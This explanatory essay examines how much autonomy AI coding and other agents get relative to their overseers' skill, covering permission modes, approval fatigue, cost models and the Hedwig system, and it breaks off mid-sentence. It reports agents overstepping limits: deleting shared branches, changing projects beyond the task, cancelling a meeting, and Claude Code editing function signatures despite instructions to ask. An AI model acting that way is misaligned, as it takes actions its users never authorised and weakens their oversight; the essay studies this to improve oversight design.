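# Matching an AI agent's autonomy to its overseer's skill

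## What an agent's autonomy is and who sets it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. Its autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's involvement. Its overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping its mistakes, often the same user who gave it the task. Some overseers are better at this than others, and the same overseer may do it well on some kinds of task and poorly on others. The companies that sell agents, and the employers and individuals who use them, face the practical question of whether to adjust the autonomy level to those differences or keep it the same for everyone. Most of the direct evidence comes from coding agents in 2025 and 2026, so it may not apply to agents that book travel or draft contracts.

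Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent mistakes, describes a developer who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Some branches are on the developer's own machine, and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, though the developer may have meant only the local branches.

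If the agent has to ask before every action, the developer gets one prompt for the listing and another for the deletion, and can refuse the deletion on seeing that it points at the server. If the agent asks only before risky actions, the developer gets a prompt only for the deletion. If it never has to ask, it deletes the branches before the developer looks. The model and its mistake are the same in all three runs. But the runs with prompts end better only if the developer reads the command and understands it. Someone who cannot tell a command that deletes a shared branch from one that deletes a local branch will probably press "approve".

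### The user's role, from operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it sorts agents by what the user still has to do. In its example, a user asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The user can take any of five roles, while the agent's model, tools and request stay the same.

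- An operator does the planning and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code once the user opens an editor.
- A collaborator splits the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; in the example the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user can take over any piece at any time.
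- A consultant gives direction. The agent plans and executes, and comes back for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it or ask for changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, for instance when it needs a password or wants confirmation of the report's format.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

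Since the model, the tools and the request never change, the agent's capability alone cannot determine its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent whose only tool is a calculator therefore has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through sums all day unsupervised.

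Capability and autonomy are somewhat less separate in actual products. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and vendors tie the two together. Anthropic, for example, offers auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in the user's place, only with its newer models. Capability therefore affects which levels of autonomy are available, but somebody still has to choose among them.

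### Who does the choosing

In coding agents, the choice is a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need approval. The table covers two of the leading products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its sources are *Choose a permission mode* for Claude Code and *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, for Codex.

| Product | Mode | What runs without the user's approval |
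|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Read-only actions |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working directory |
| Claude Code | Plan | Reading and exploratory commands; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code | Auto | Nearly everything, subject to automated checks |
| Claude Code | Don't ask | Read-only actions and tools on a list approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
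| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with almost no checks |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Reading and editing in the workspace, and routine local commands |
| Codex | Approve for me | The same, plus requests that an automated reviewer accepts |
| Codex | Full access | Edits anywhere on the computer, and commands with network access |

In an auto-approve mode, an agent acts without asking first. How dangerous this is depends partly on what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the approval policy, which governs when Codex must stop and ask, from the sandbox, which limits what Codex can touch. This is close to Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy, which the approval policy sets, and agency, which the sandbox reduces. An agent that never asks but runs in a sandbox with no network access and nothing valuable to delete may worry its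 overseer less than one that asks often but can reach the company's live database.

The vendor first sets an agent's autonomy by choosing the default mode, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen differently. Claude Code sessions used to begin in Manual mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change. By late November, Anthropic had extended that default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. As of September 2026, OpenAI advised users to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Its desktop app leaves the two looser modes out of the menu until the user enables them in the settings. The difference between the vendors is smaller than it looks, because Codex in "Ask for approval" already edits files and runs routine commands without asking, which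 Claude Code in Manual mode does not.

Users can override the default. In Claude Code, they can switch modes mid-session with a keystroke or set a starting mode for one session, one project or a whole machine. In auto mode, they can also state a limit in plain language, such as "don't push", and the checking model then blocks matching actions until they lift it. However, a project's own settings file cannot switch on auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot give the agent that opens it more autonomy this way. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut that let Codex write in its workspace with no approval step. Users who want that behaviour must now set the sandbox and the approval policy separately.

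An employer's administrator can set an agent's default level of autonomy or put a limit on it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls the defaults "managed defaults", which users may change during a session, and the limits "requirements", which users cannot override. Claude Code's administrators can also choose a starting mode that users are free to switch out of, or remove auto mode and bypass mode.

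The products differ in whether the limit can vary between people. OpenAI lets administrators assign different requirements to different groups of users; someone who belongs to several groups gets only the first matching rule. Settings in Anthropic's central console apply to everyone in the organisation. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that employers can still vary settings by group if they send a separate file or device profile to one group's machines, or run their own gateway, which can deliver different settings to each group. None of these controls takes a measure of the user's skill as an input, though an administrator could group people by tested ability, just as they could by department or seniority.

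An agent also helps set its own autonomy by deciding when to stop and ask. If its user acts as a consultant or an approver, the agent has to judge when to call on them, and Feng and colleagues list reliably recognizing consequential actions as an open problem. Claude Code's auto mode also starts prompting the user again after the checking model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users cannot change these limits. Increasing the agent's autonomy is harder because, according to Anthropic, asking Claude in chat to change the permission mode does not work.

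Law can also affect an agent's level of autonomy, though in Claude Code it does so indirectly. When an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the United States law that protects the privacy of health information, sessions start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another. Auto mode and bypass mode stay available, so the configuration changes the default level of autonomy but not the limit. A stricter law could require a person's approval for a whole class of actions.

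### Four policies

Whoever holds these controls can use them to carry out one of four policies, which differ in what the level depends on.

A "one level for all" policy gives everyone the same setting for every task. An employer has roughly this policy if it removes auto mode through Anthropic's central console and allows nothing looser than Manual.

When autonomy is set per task, the level depends on the work. Anthropic suggests Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and bypass mode only inside isolated containers. Even with auto mode as the default, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions so that bad edits are easier to undo. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit; otherwise, it recommends read-only access. Feng and colleagues'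 proposed "autonomy certificate" also belongs in this category. A third party would cap an agent's level based on its technical specifications and environment, without considering the competence of the person in charge.

An autonomy level set per person stays the same for that overseer from task to task. Among current controls, OpenAI's group requirements come closest to this. A company could use them to limit new hires' agents to read-only access while letting senior engineers' agents write files.

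An agent's autonomy can be set for each combination of person and task. A database specialist might let an agent restructure a test database unattended, while a web designer would have to approve each step. For a page layout, their levels of autonomy would be reversed. An administrator could approximate this in Codex by combining group rules with its machine-specific sandbox limits, but the machine is only a rough indication of the kind of task.

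Even if an agent's autonomy should depend on its overseer's skill, it does not automatically follow that less skilled overseers should get more approval prompts. An overseer who is good at catching mistakes can fix more of them afterwards, which is a reason to let the agent run without asking. But that overseer also gets more out of each prompt than a novice does, which is a reason to keep the prompts. A novice who would approve anything gains little from extra prompts, and a tighter sandbox may help more.

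### How oversight succeeds and fails

Oversight skill is a person's ability to catch and correct an agent's mistakes on a given kind of task. An accountant who notices that an agent has booked a loan as income may be unable to find mistakes in the script that produced the spreadsheet. Job titles and years of experience are at best proxies for this skill.

An overseer's skill is of little use if they don't check the agent's work, and whether they check depends a good deal on trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. For example, a developer who has seen an agent rename variables flawlessly but mishandle time zones skims the renaming and reads every line of date arithmetic. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, as when a reviewer suspects that a function exposes customer data but drops the matter after reading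 the agent's note that the function is safe. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually worked. After forty clean changes, for instance, a reviewer merges the next one without opening it.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many routine approval requests. For example, a user who has approved dozens of harmless commands approves the next one by reflex, and it deletes a folder. Anthropic also describes how people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Feng and colleagues raise the problem for the approver role in particular, where they fear "meaningless rubber stamping". Fatigue resembles complacency, but it comes from the number of requests rather than the agent's good record. Asking less often might therefore relieve fatigue without reducing complacency.

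### Four positions

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about who or what should set the level of autonomy. One position is that an agent should have more freedom on the kinds of task where its overseer has shown they can catch its mistakes, and less on others. Another leaves the level to users, who know their own work and learn how an agent behaves, and who set it through the choices they make as they work. A third bases the level on how reliable the agent is and how much damage an action could do, and applies the same rules whoever the overseer is. The last holds that no individual overseer, however skilled, is dependable enough to ensure safety, which has to come from sandboxes, automated checks and other people's review.

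## The case for fitting autonomy to the person and the task

An approval prevents a mistake only if the approver can recognise it, so the case for fitting autonomy to the person and the task depends on how much that ability varies. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, described in a later section, in which self-described beginners caught and fixed one in six of a coding agent's silent defects (errors that trigger no warning or failed check), while advanced programmers caught and fixed four in seven. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. If those figures are close to typical, the protection a single approval rule gives varies greatly with the approver and the task.

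Showing the overseer more of the agent's activity does not close this gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that an autonomy level can be based only on evidence an overseer can inspect. Logs and live monitoring give the overseer more to inspect, but once the agent is more competent than the overseer, the overseer can watch every step and still not know whether the result is right.

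Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, reaches a similar view from a much more ordinary case, repairing a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists. Eisele argues that confirming that a change worked is not enough to justify trusting the agent that made it. The decision also depends on how much the person knows about that specific task, how far the damage from a mistake could spread, whether they could recover, and who else relies on the system. Only the first of these four factors is about the person. A hobbyist who knows little about Linux might reasonably let an agent work freely on a spare machine, since the worst outcome is an evening spent reinstalling it. The same hobbyist should be far more careful with the same agent on a server that runs a clinic's appointments.

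### Earlier work on adjustable autonomy

Researchers were working on versions of this idea, which they called adjustable autonomy, long before language models. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* uses the term to mean changing an agent's autonomy as the situation changes. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an early example, a calendar assistant called LookOut, which estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, including the chance that asking would bother the user needlessly.

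In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) include the decision-maker's competence in their model. They assign an expected quality to each person or agent's handling of each decision, so someone can score well on one decision and badly on another. The model also subtracts a penalty for waiting for an answer and accounts for the chance that no answer comes. The agent picks the sequence of handovers with the highest expected value.

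Scerri and colleagues developed the model after a simpler system went wrong. The Electric Elves were software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, each assistant learned from its user's past choices when to hand over a decision, and acted alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. One assistant generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The replacement could ask the user, delay the meeting to give the user more time to reply, and decide for itself only if the wait became too disruptive. Scerri and colleagues report that it made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months.

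This is good evidence against rigid handover rules, but weaker evidence for grading people by skill. The Elves' users usually knew better than the software whether they would attend a meeting, and the main uncertainty was whether they would answer in time. Someone reviewing an agent's code, by contrast, may answer immediately but be wrong.

Later work has similar limits. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) designed a system that models its own competence and the human feedback available to it. It learns from experience how much autonomy it can handle, taking into account the burden of human help. They tested it on robot delivery and autonomous driving problems. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people played a computer game with an AI partner, sorting documents and books in a simulated office.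 Teams performed best when the partner adjusted its autonomy to the situation rather than keeping it at a fixed level. However, the game rewarded coordination and did not require players to catch hidden mistakes.

### When a review is worth its cost

A worked example shows where an overseer's skill changes the right level of autonomy. Suppose a task is worth $40 to the person delegating it, and the agent makes a harmful mistake 5% of the time. A review costs $10 of the overseer's time. A mistake costs nothing more if the overseer catches it, but costs an amount *L*, the potential loss, if it slips through. The overseer never flags correct work. The beginner catches 1/6 of errors and the advanced overseer 4/7, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, though these rates are rough because they come from groups of only six and seven people. The other numbers are illustrative.

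Without review, the expected gain from delegating is $40 − 0.05 × *L*. This stays positive until the potential loss reaches $800.

With review, the gain is $30 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × *L*, where *d* is the detection rate (the share of errors the overseer catches) and *L* is the potential loss. For the beginner, the gain falls to zero at a potential loss of $720, a lower threshold than with no review. The beginner's review saves more than it costs only once the potential loss passes $1,200, and at that point delegation loses about $20 a run with or without review. So the beginner's review never makes an unprofitable delegation profitable, whatever the stakes.

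The advanced overseer's review is worth its $10 once the potential loss exceeds $350, and it keeps delegation profitable up to $1,400. Skill therefore matters in a middle band:

- Below $350, both people should let the agent run without review.
- Between $350 and $800, both should delegate, but only the advanced overseer should bother to review.
- Between $800 and $1,400, the advanced overseer should delegate and review, and the beginner should not delegate.
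- Above $1,400, neither should delegate on these terms.

Note that in the second band it is the beginner whose agent runs unattended.

Inside the band, a uniform rule costs money. If everyone must review and approve each run, then at a potential loss of $1,000 the advanced overseer gains about $9 a run and the beginner loses about $12. Forbidding the task to everyone avoids the beginner's loss but gives up the advanced overseer's gain.

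In this model, review raises the stakes at which delegation is profitable only if the overseer's detection rate exceeds the cost of review divided by the value of the task, which here is 10/40, or one in four. The agent's error rate doesn't affect this condition. If the agent improved until it erred only 1% of the time, every dollar threshold above would be five times higher, and the advanced overseer's review would be useful from $1,750 to $7,000, but the beginner's review would still never make an unprofitable delegation profitable. Better agents would move the band to higher stakes without eliminating it. Reducing the cost of review to $5 would help the beginner a little, raising the limit for profitable delegation from $800 to $840.

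*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for when a person should check a field that software has read from a financial document. Review has the lower expected loss when the probability that the field is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, *c* is the cost of reviewing and *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error. With the example's numbers, this rule gives the same thresholds of $1,200 and $350. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best when reviewers, review costs and consequences differ.

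*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the possibility that an unreviewed error spreads into later actions. In its sample calculation, people review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. But the formula treats any reviewed action as harmless, so it leaves out the reviewer's skill. If errors don't spread, the formula calls for review whenever the expected harm exceeds the review cost. Allowing for errors the reviewer misses, the expected harm must exceed 1.75 times the review cost for the advanced overseer and six times for the beginner.

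The worked example assumes no false alarms, which favours weak overseers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates reviewers who can make things worse. Automation alone was 92.7% accurate. When the system passed cases to a reviewer it assumed was always right, a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, letting the system allow for this cut the share of cases it passed on from 44.0% to 36.8% and reduced costs by about a fifth. Accuracy was still only 84.2%, so allowing for the reviewer's weakness helped but didn't make up for it.

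### What to give a weak overseer

More prompts are a poor remedy. Suppose the beginner reviews every run twice, for $20, and the second review catches a sixth of the errors the first missed. Together, the reviews catch about 31% of errors, but delegation now stops paying at $576 because the second review costs more than it saves. Real second reviews are probably less effective than this, since someone who did not understand a command the first time will often miss the same error again.

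Handing the review to the advanced overseer restores the $1,400 limit. If that person's time costs twice as much, the limit falls to about $933, which is still better than having no reviewer. Keeping the beginner's review as well is wasteful because it lowers the limit to $1,120, assuming each review costs $10 and the two reviewers' misses are independent.

The other remedy is to limit the damage the agent can do. If a sandbox, tighter permissions or a reliable backup reduces the potential loss from $1,000 to $300, the beginner can let the agent run without review and gain an average of $25 each time. This works no matter how little the beginner knows, as long as someone competent set up the safeguard.

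### The overconfident beginner

All of this assumes that overseers know how skilled they are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the less experienced participants caught fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

A beginner who catches 1/6 of errors but believes they catch 90% would accept a task with a potential loss of $5,000, because they expect to gain $30 − 0.05 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $5. Their true expected result is a loss of about $178. They would need to catch 88% of errors to break even. Even the advanced overseer, who catches 57%, would lose about $77 per run on average.

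The beginner may not find this out for some time. An error gets past them in only about one run in 24, and in the other 23 they come out $30 ahead. They have roughly a 65% chance of completing ten runs in a row without a loss, which they could easily take as proof of careful supervision. This is a strong reason to base the level of autonomy on errors a person has demonstrably caught, if anyone can measure that well enough, and to give little weight to their confidence.

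### Two people and three tasks

The table applies the example to a software developer and a bookkeeper. Each catches 4/7 of errors in their own field and 1/6 in the other's. Every task has the same value, error rate and review cost as before. "Observer" and "approver" are two of the roles Feng and colleagues define.

| Task | Potential loss | Developer's level | Bookkeeper's level |
|---|---|---|---|
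| Reformat an internal report | $200 | Observer: the agent runs unattended | Observer: the agent runs unattended |
| Change the script that calculates refunds | $1,000 | Approver: the developer checks the change before it takes effect | Draft only: the developer has to approve |
| Post the month's invoices to the ledger | $1,000 | Draft only: the bookkeeper has to approve | Approver: the bookkeeper checks the entries before the agent posts them |

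Neither person deserves more trust overall. If the company gave the developer a high autonomy level for every task because they program well, it would rely on them to spot a misposted invoice. If it set levels by task alone, it would have to treat both people the same on the refund script, although only one of them can read it.

### Objections

#### Novices may need agents most

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that agents will be useful mainly where users cannot do the work themselves because they lack the knowledge, expertise or speed. A rule that restricts unskilled overseers could therefore take agents away from the people who gain most from them. Delegating a database query saves a few minutes for someone who can already write one, but it may give someone who can't a working product they could not otherwise have had.

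Part of the reply is that the rule restricts less than it seems to. When the stakes are low, the beginner in the example can leave the agent unattended, just as the expert can. When the stakes are higher, the beginner can still take on the task by using a sandbox or having a colleague review the work. This reply works better inside a company, because someone working alone may have no colleague to ask and may not know how to build a sandbox.

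A more awkward problem is that the example gives the task the same value for both people. Suppose the beginner would otherwise have to go without something worth $200 to them. Delegation without review is then worthwhile up to a potential loss of $4,000, and even their weak review raises that limit to $4,560. So a level of autonomy based on skill alone will sometimes be too strict, because it ignores how much the person needs the work. This objection is strongest when only the user would bear the losses, since they might reasonably choose to take the risk. It is much weaker when customers or colleagues would bear them, so Eisele's question about who else relies on the system matters here.

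#### The paperwork could cost more than it saves

A company with 200 employees and 30 kinds of task has 6,000 pairings of employee and task. Most should not need individual attention, because skill changes the right level of autonomy only in the middle band. The company can set one level for everyone on tasks well below the band and another on tasks well above it.

Inside the band, whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how often the task comes up. Suppose it costs $500 to assess one person on one kind of task. With a potential loss of $1,000, letting an advanced overseer delegate gains about $8.60 a run compared with not delegating, so the assessment pays for itself after 59 runs. With a potential loss of $1,300, it takes 234 runs. These figures leave out the cost of assessing people who don't qualify. For a task that comes up twice a year, one rule for everyone is cheaper, even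 if it fits some people badly.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) separates how much authority an agent may have on a class of tasks from how to allocate scarce review effort within that limit. A company could do the same by setting broad limits for each kind of task and spending its assessment budget on finding a few good reviewers for the tasks where review prevents the most damage. That would capture much of the benefit of fitting autonomy to the person without a separate setting for every employee.

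#### People who only get easy tasks may never improve

If beginners oversee agents only where mistakes do little harm, they may never learn to catch serious ones. The example's advice that beginners skip reviews when stakes are low makes this worse, because reviewing is how they would get practice. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that AI may help finish the work but often does not help with learning. Eisele considers learning alongside the agent essential to keeping the ability to question what it does.

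The employer can treat some reviews as training. When the potential loss is $300, a beginner's $10 review prevents about $2.50 of expected losses, so the practice costs $7.50 net. That seems cheap if it produces a better overseer. A graduated licence, which widens permission in stages as a person shows competence, would give the beginner something to work towards. But an employer that counts only errors caught will be tempted to save the money by skipping these reviews. Whether such practice improves supervision is an empirical question.

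#### The user may not be the overseer

An employee may set an agent to work while someone in another department checks the result, or a customer may use an agent that the seller's staff supervise. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements for checking delegated work: the person who delegates it can check it, have a third party check it, leave the checking to the agent, or leave the work unchecked.

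Under the first two arrangements, there is still a case for fitting the level of autonomy to a person, but that person is whoever does the checking. Their availability matters as well as their skill, as it did for the Electric Elves. A specialist who takes three days to look at a request may be less useful than a slightly less skilled reviewer who looks at it within the hour.

The organisation may also limit an agent's autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for, and that reversibility needs careful evaluation. It counts a change that a coding agent saves in version control as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. A company might therefore refuse to let even its best engineer's agent control the plant, and adjust autonomy to each overseer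 only below that limit.

If an agent checks its own work or nobody checks it, as may happen when it answers thousands of customers at once, it has no overseer whose skill could determine its level of autonomy.

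## The case for letting each user's choices set the level

A company could skip the testing and let each person decide how much freedom to give an agent. People can do this by picking a permission mode, by writing rules in advance, or by approving and refusing actions while software learns from their decisions. The autonomy level would still vary by person and task, but it would depend on what users choose rather than how well they catch mistakes.

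### What users know about their own work

Only the developer who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" knew which branches they meant. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case from their interviews with 18 software practitioners. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, and only the user could tell that it had gone beyond the task.

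Users also know where the agent is running and what they could undo. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered detailed questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, 67% were less willing if the request did not fit the task, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. These are self-reports, but the distinctions are sensible, and a vendor choosing one default for everybody cannot make them.

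The same person may want different levels of autonomy for different jobs. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports on 20 students who used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. They were mostly comfortable letting it proceed, but they wanted to approve its actions far more when it handled email than on any other task.

Such choices are regular enough for software to predict. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's decisions about which data an agent could use. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it was most confident. Without any of a person's own history, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier decisions raised its accuracy by 10.8%. So users might not have to spell out all their preferences. But accuracy here means agreement with the user, so correctly predicting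 a bad decision also counts as a success.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the user in charge most explicitly. By default, the agent starts nothing on its own. The user sorts tasks into tiers, for instance by how sensitive the data are or how easily someone could reverse the result, and allows the agent to start tasks in some of them. If a decision comes up while the user is away, the agent saves it for the user or declines the task.

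### The cost of mandatory approvals

Approving every step takes time and attention. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains.

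This evidence counts both for and against letting users set the level. People turned on auto-approve because they got too many prompts, but auto-approve then allowed the damage. The reports also can't show how often auto-approve goes wrong, since people rarely file one when nothing breaks.

Users may do better making a few large decisions than approving every action. Anthropic explains in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that its apps let people set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. On tasks with dozens of actions, users can tire of approving each one. In Claude Code's plan mode, they make one decision on the whole plan and can still step in later.

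In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic argues that it is too early for oversight rules to prescribe particular forms of interaction. It expects that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It bases this on Claude Code's experienced users, who approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic proposes judging oversight by whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

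A stop button is not enough to pass that test, since someone who cannot read the agent's commands will not know when to press it. Some actions also finish too quickly to stop. For example, an agent can delete a shared branch in under a second, so watching it helps only if the team can restore the branch afterwards. Anthropic's test therefore gives users some choice over the agent's autonomy, but their preference alone does not justify a given level.

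The recommendation is also broader than its evidence, which comes overwhelmingly from software, where people can run and review the output before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in rules that don't slow them down.

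### Rules that users write in advance

The most direct way to give users control is to let them write standing rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group reviewed every action, and another saw only those that an automated reviewer passed on. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

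The rule-writers did worst, blocking about 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 60% for those who approved everything individually and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. Only the gap with individual approval stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act, and then they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

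A defender of user choice could reply that people sometimes welcome an agent going beyond the task. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and some may have done so because they were glad of the call. However, outcomes under people's own rules matched their previously stated preferences no better than outcomes under the automated reviewer did. Nobody's real money or data was at stake, and the four broad categories may have been too coarse for anyone to commit to "allow" or "never", so a more flexible system might do better.

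### Learning the level from approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, May 2026) presents a coding agent of the same name that adjusts how often it consults a developer based on how that developer has responded before.

The design started from a survey of 21 software engineers. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twenty of the 21 had at least eight years of programming experience, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners, who are perhaps the most likely to prefer more autonomy than they can oversee.

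Hedwig works in five steps:

1. It records approvals, refusals, corrections, changes to plans, test results and how carefully the developer reviews each change.
2. It sorts the developer's plain-language instructions into hard constraints and guidance. "Never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a constraint, which the program enforces whatever the AI model decides. A request to reuse existing code becomes guidance, which Hedwig adds to the model's instructions when it is relevant. The developer confirms how Hedwig has classified each instruction.
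3. If no constraint settles the matter, a logistic regression scores the proposed action from 0 to 1. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it touches security, the model's confidence, and past approvals and refusals.
4. The score leads to one of three outcomes. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 proceed silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 proceed but carry a flag for later inspection, and those below 0.20 wait while Hedwig asks the developer.
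5. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig updates the regression. It keeps separate weights for each code repository.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and converts *z* into a score *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The standard update changes each weight by η(*y* − *p*)*x*, where *x* is the feature's value, η is a small constant, and *y* is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if they refused. The score is therefore a prediction of approval. If a developer approves a change that contains a bug, the weights move as they would have for a sound change.

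Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They simulated a cautious developer, who refused every change to interfaces, data models and configuration, and a permissive one, who approved 19 changes out of 20. Each had a synthetic history of 20 decisions, which Hedwig processed three times. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which had the same preferences written into an instruction file. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations called for a check-in.

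| Simulated developer | System | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with instructions | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | Claude Code without instructions | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with instructions | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig's recall (the share of needed check-ins it made) was 1.00, against 0.50 for Claude Code with instructions. Claude Code changed two function signatures, which define how other code calls a function, despite instructions to ask first. This is a fair argument for enforcing rules outside the model. But the difference comes from two operations in a single run, the developers were imaginary, and the reference labels came from a model. The evaluation measured whether Hedwig asked when its developer would want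 it to, not whether any developer caught a mistake.

It is also unclear how much the learning contributed, because Hedwig follows a simpler rule as well. If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, it checks in less and stops asking for approval of low-risk plans. Either mechanism could explain why the permissive developer got four check-ins and the cautious one six. In a separate exercise with 15 simulated decisions, the weight on risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards asking for the permissive one, the opposite of what one would expect. Other features may have compensated, but this makes it harder to attribute the difference in check-ins to the regression.

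### Approvals show trust, not skill

The main objection to learning from approvals is that a careful expert and someone who clicks "approve" without reading can leave almost the same record. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a perfect overseer approves 95% of an agent's changes, the advanced programmer about 97%, the beginner about 99%, and someone who never looks 100%. All of them pass Hedwig's 90% threshold, the least skilled by the widest margin. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A low approval rate can mislead too, since a nervous beginner who refuses harmless commands looks discerning.

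An approval may not show trust. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." The researchers warn designers of adaptive permission systems not to treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code review, where reviewers' approvals rose while their comments fell by 28%.

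The beginner in the worked example should not be delegating this task without help, but a long run of approvals gives Hedwig no reason to send it to anyone else. Being asked less often does not necessarily harm a weak overseer. At a potential loss of $1,000, the beginner loses slightly less without a review than with one.

Several of Hedwig's safeguards limit the damage:

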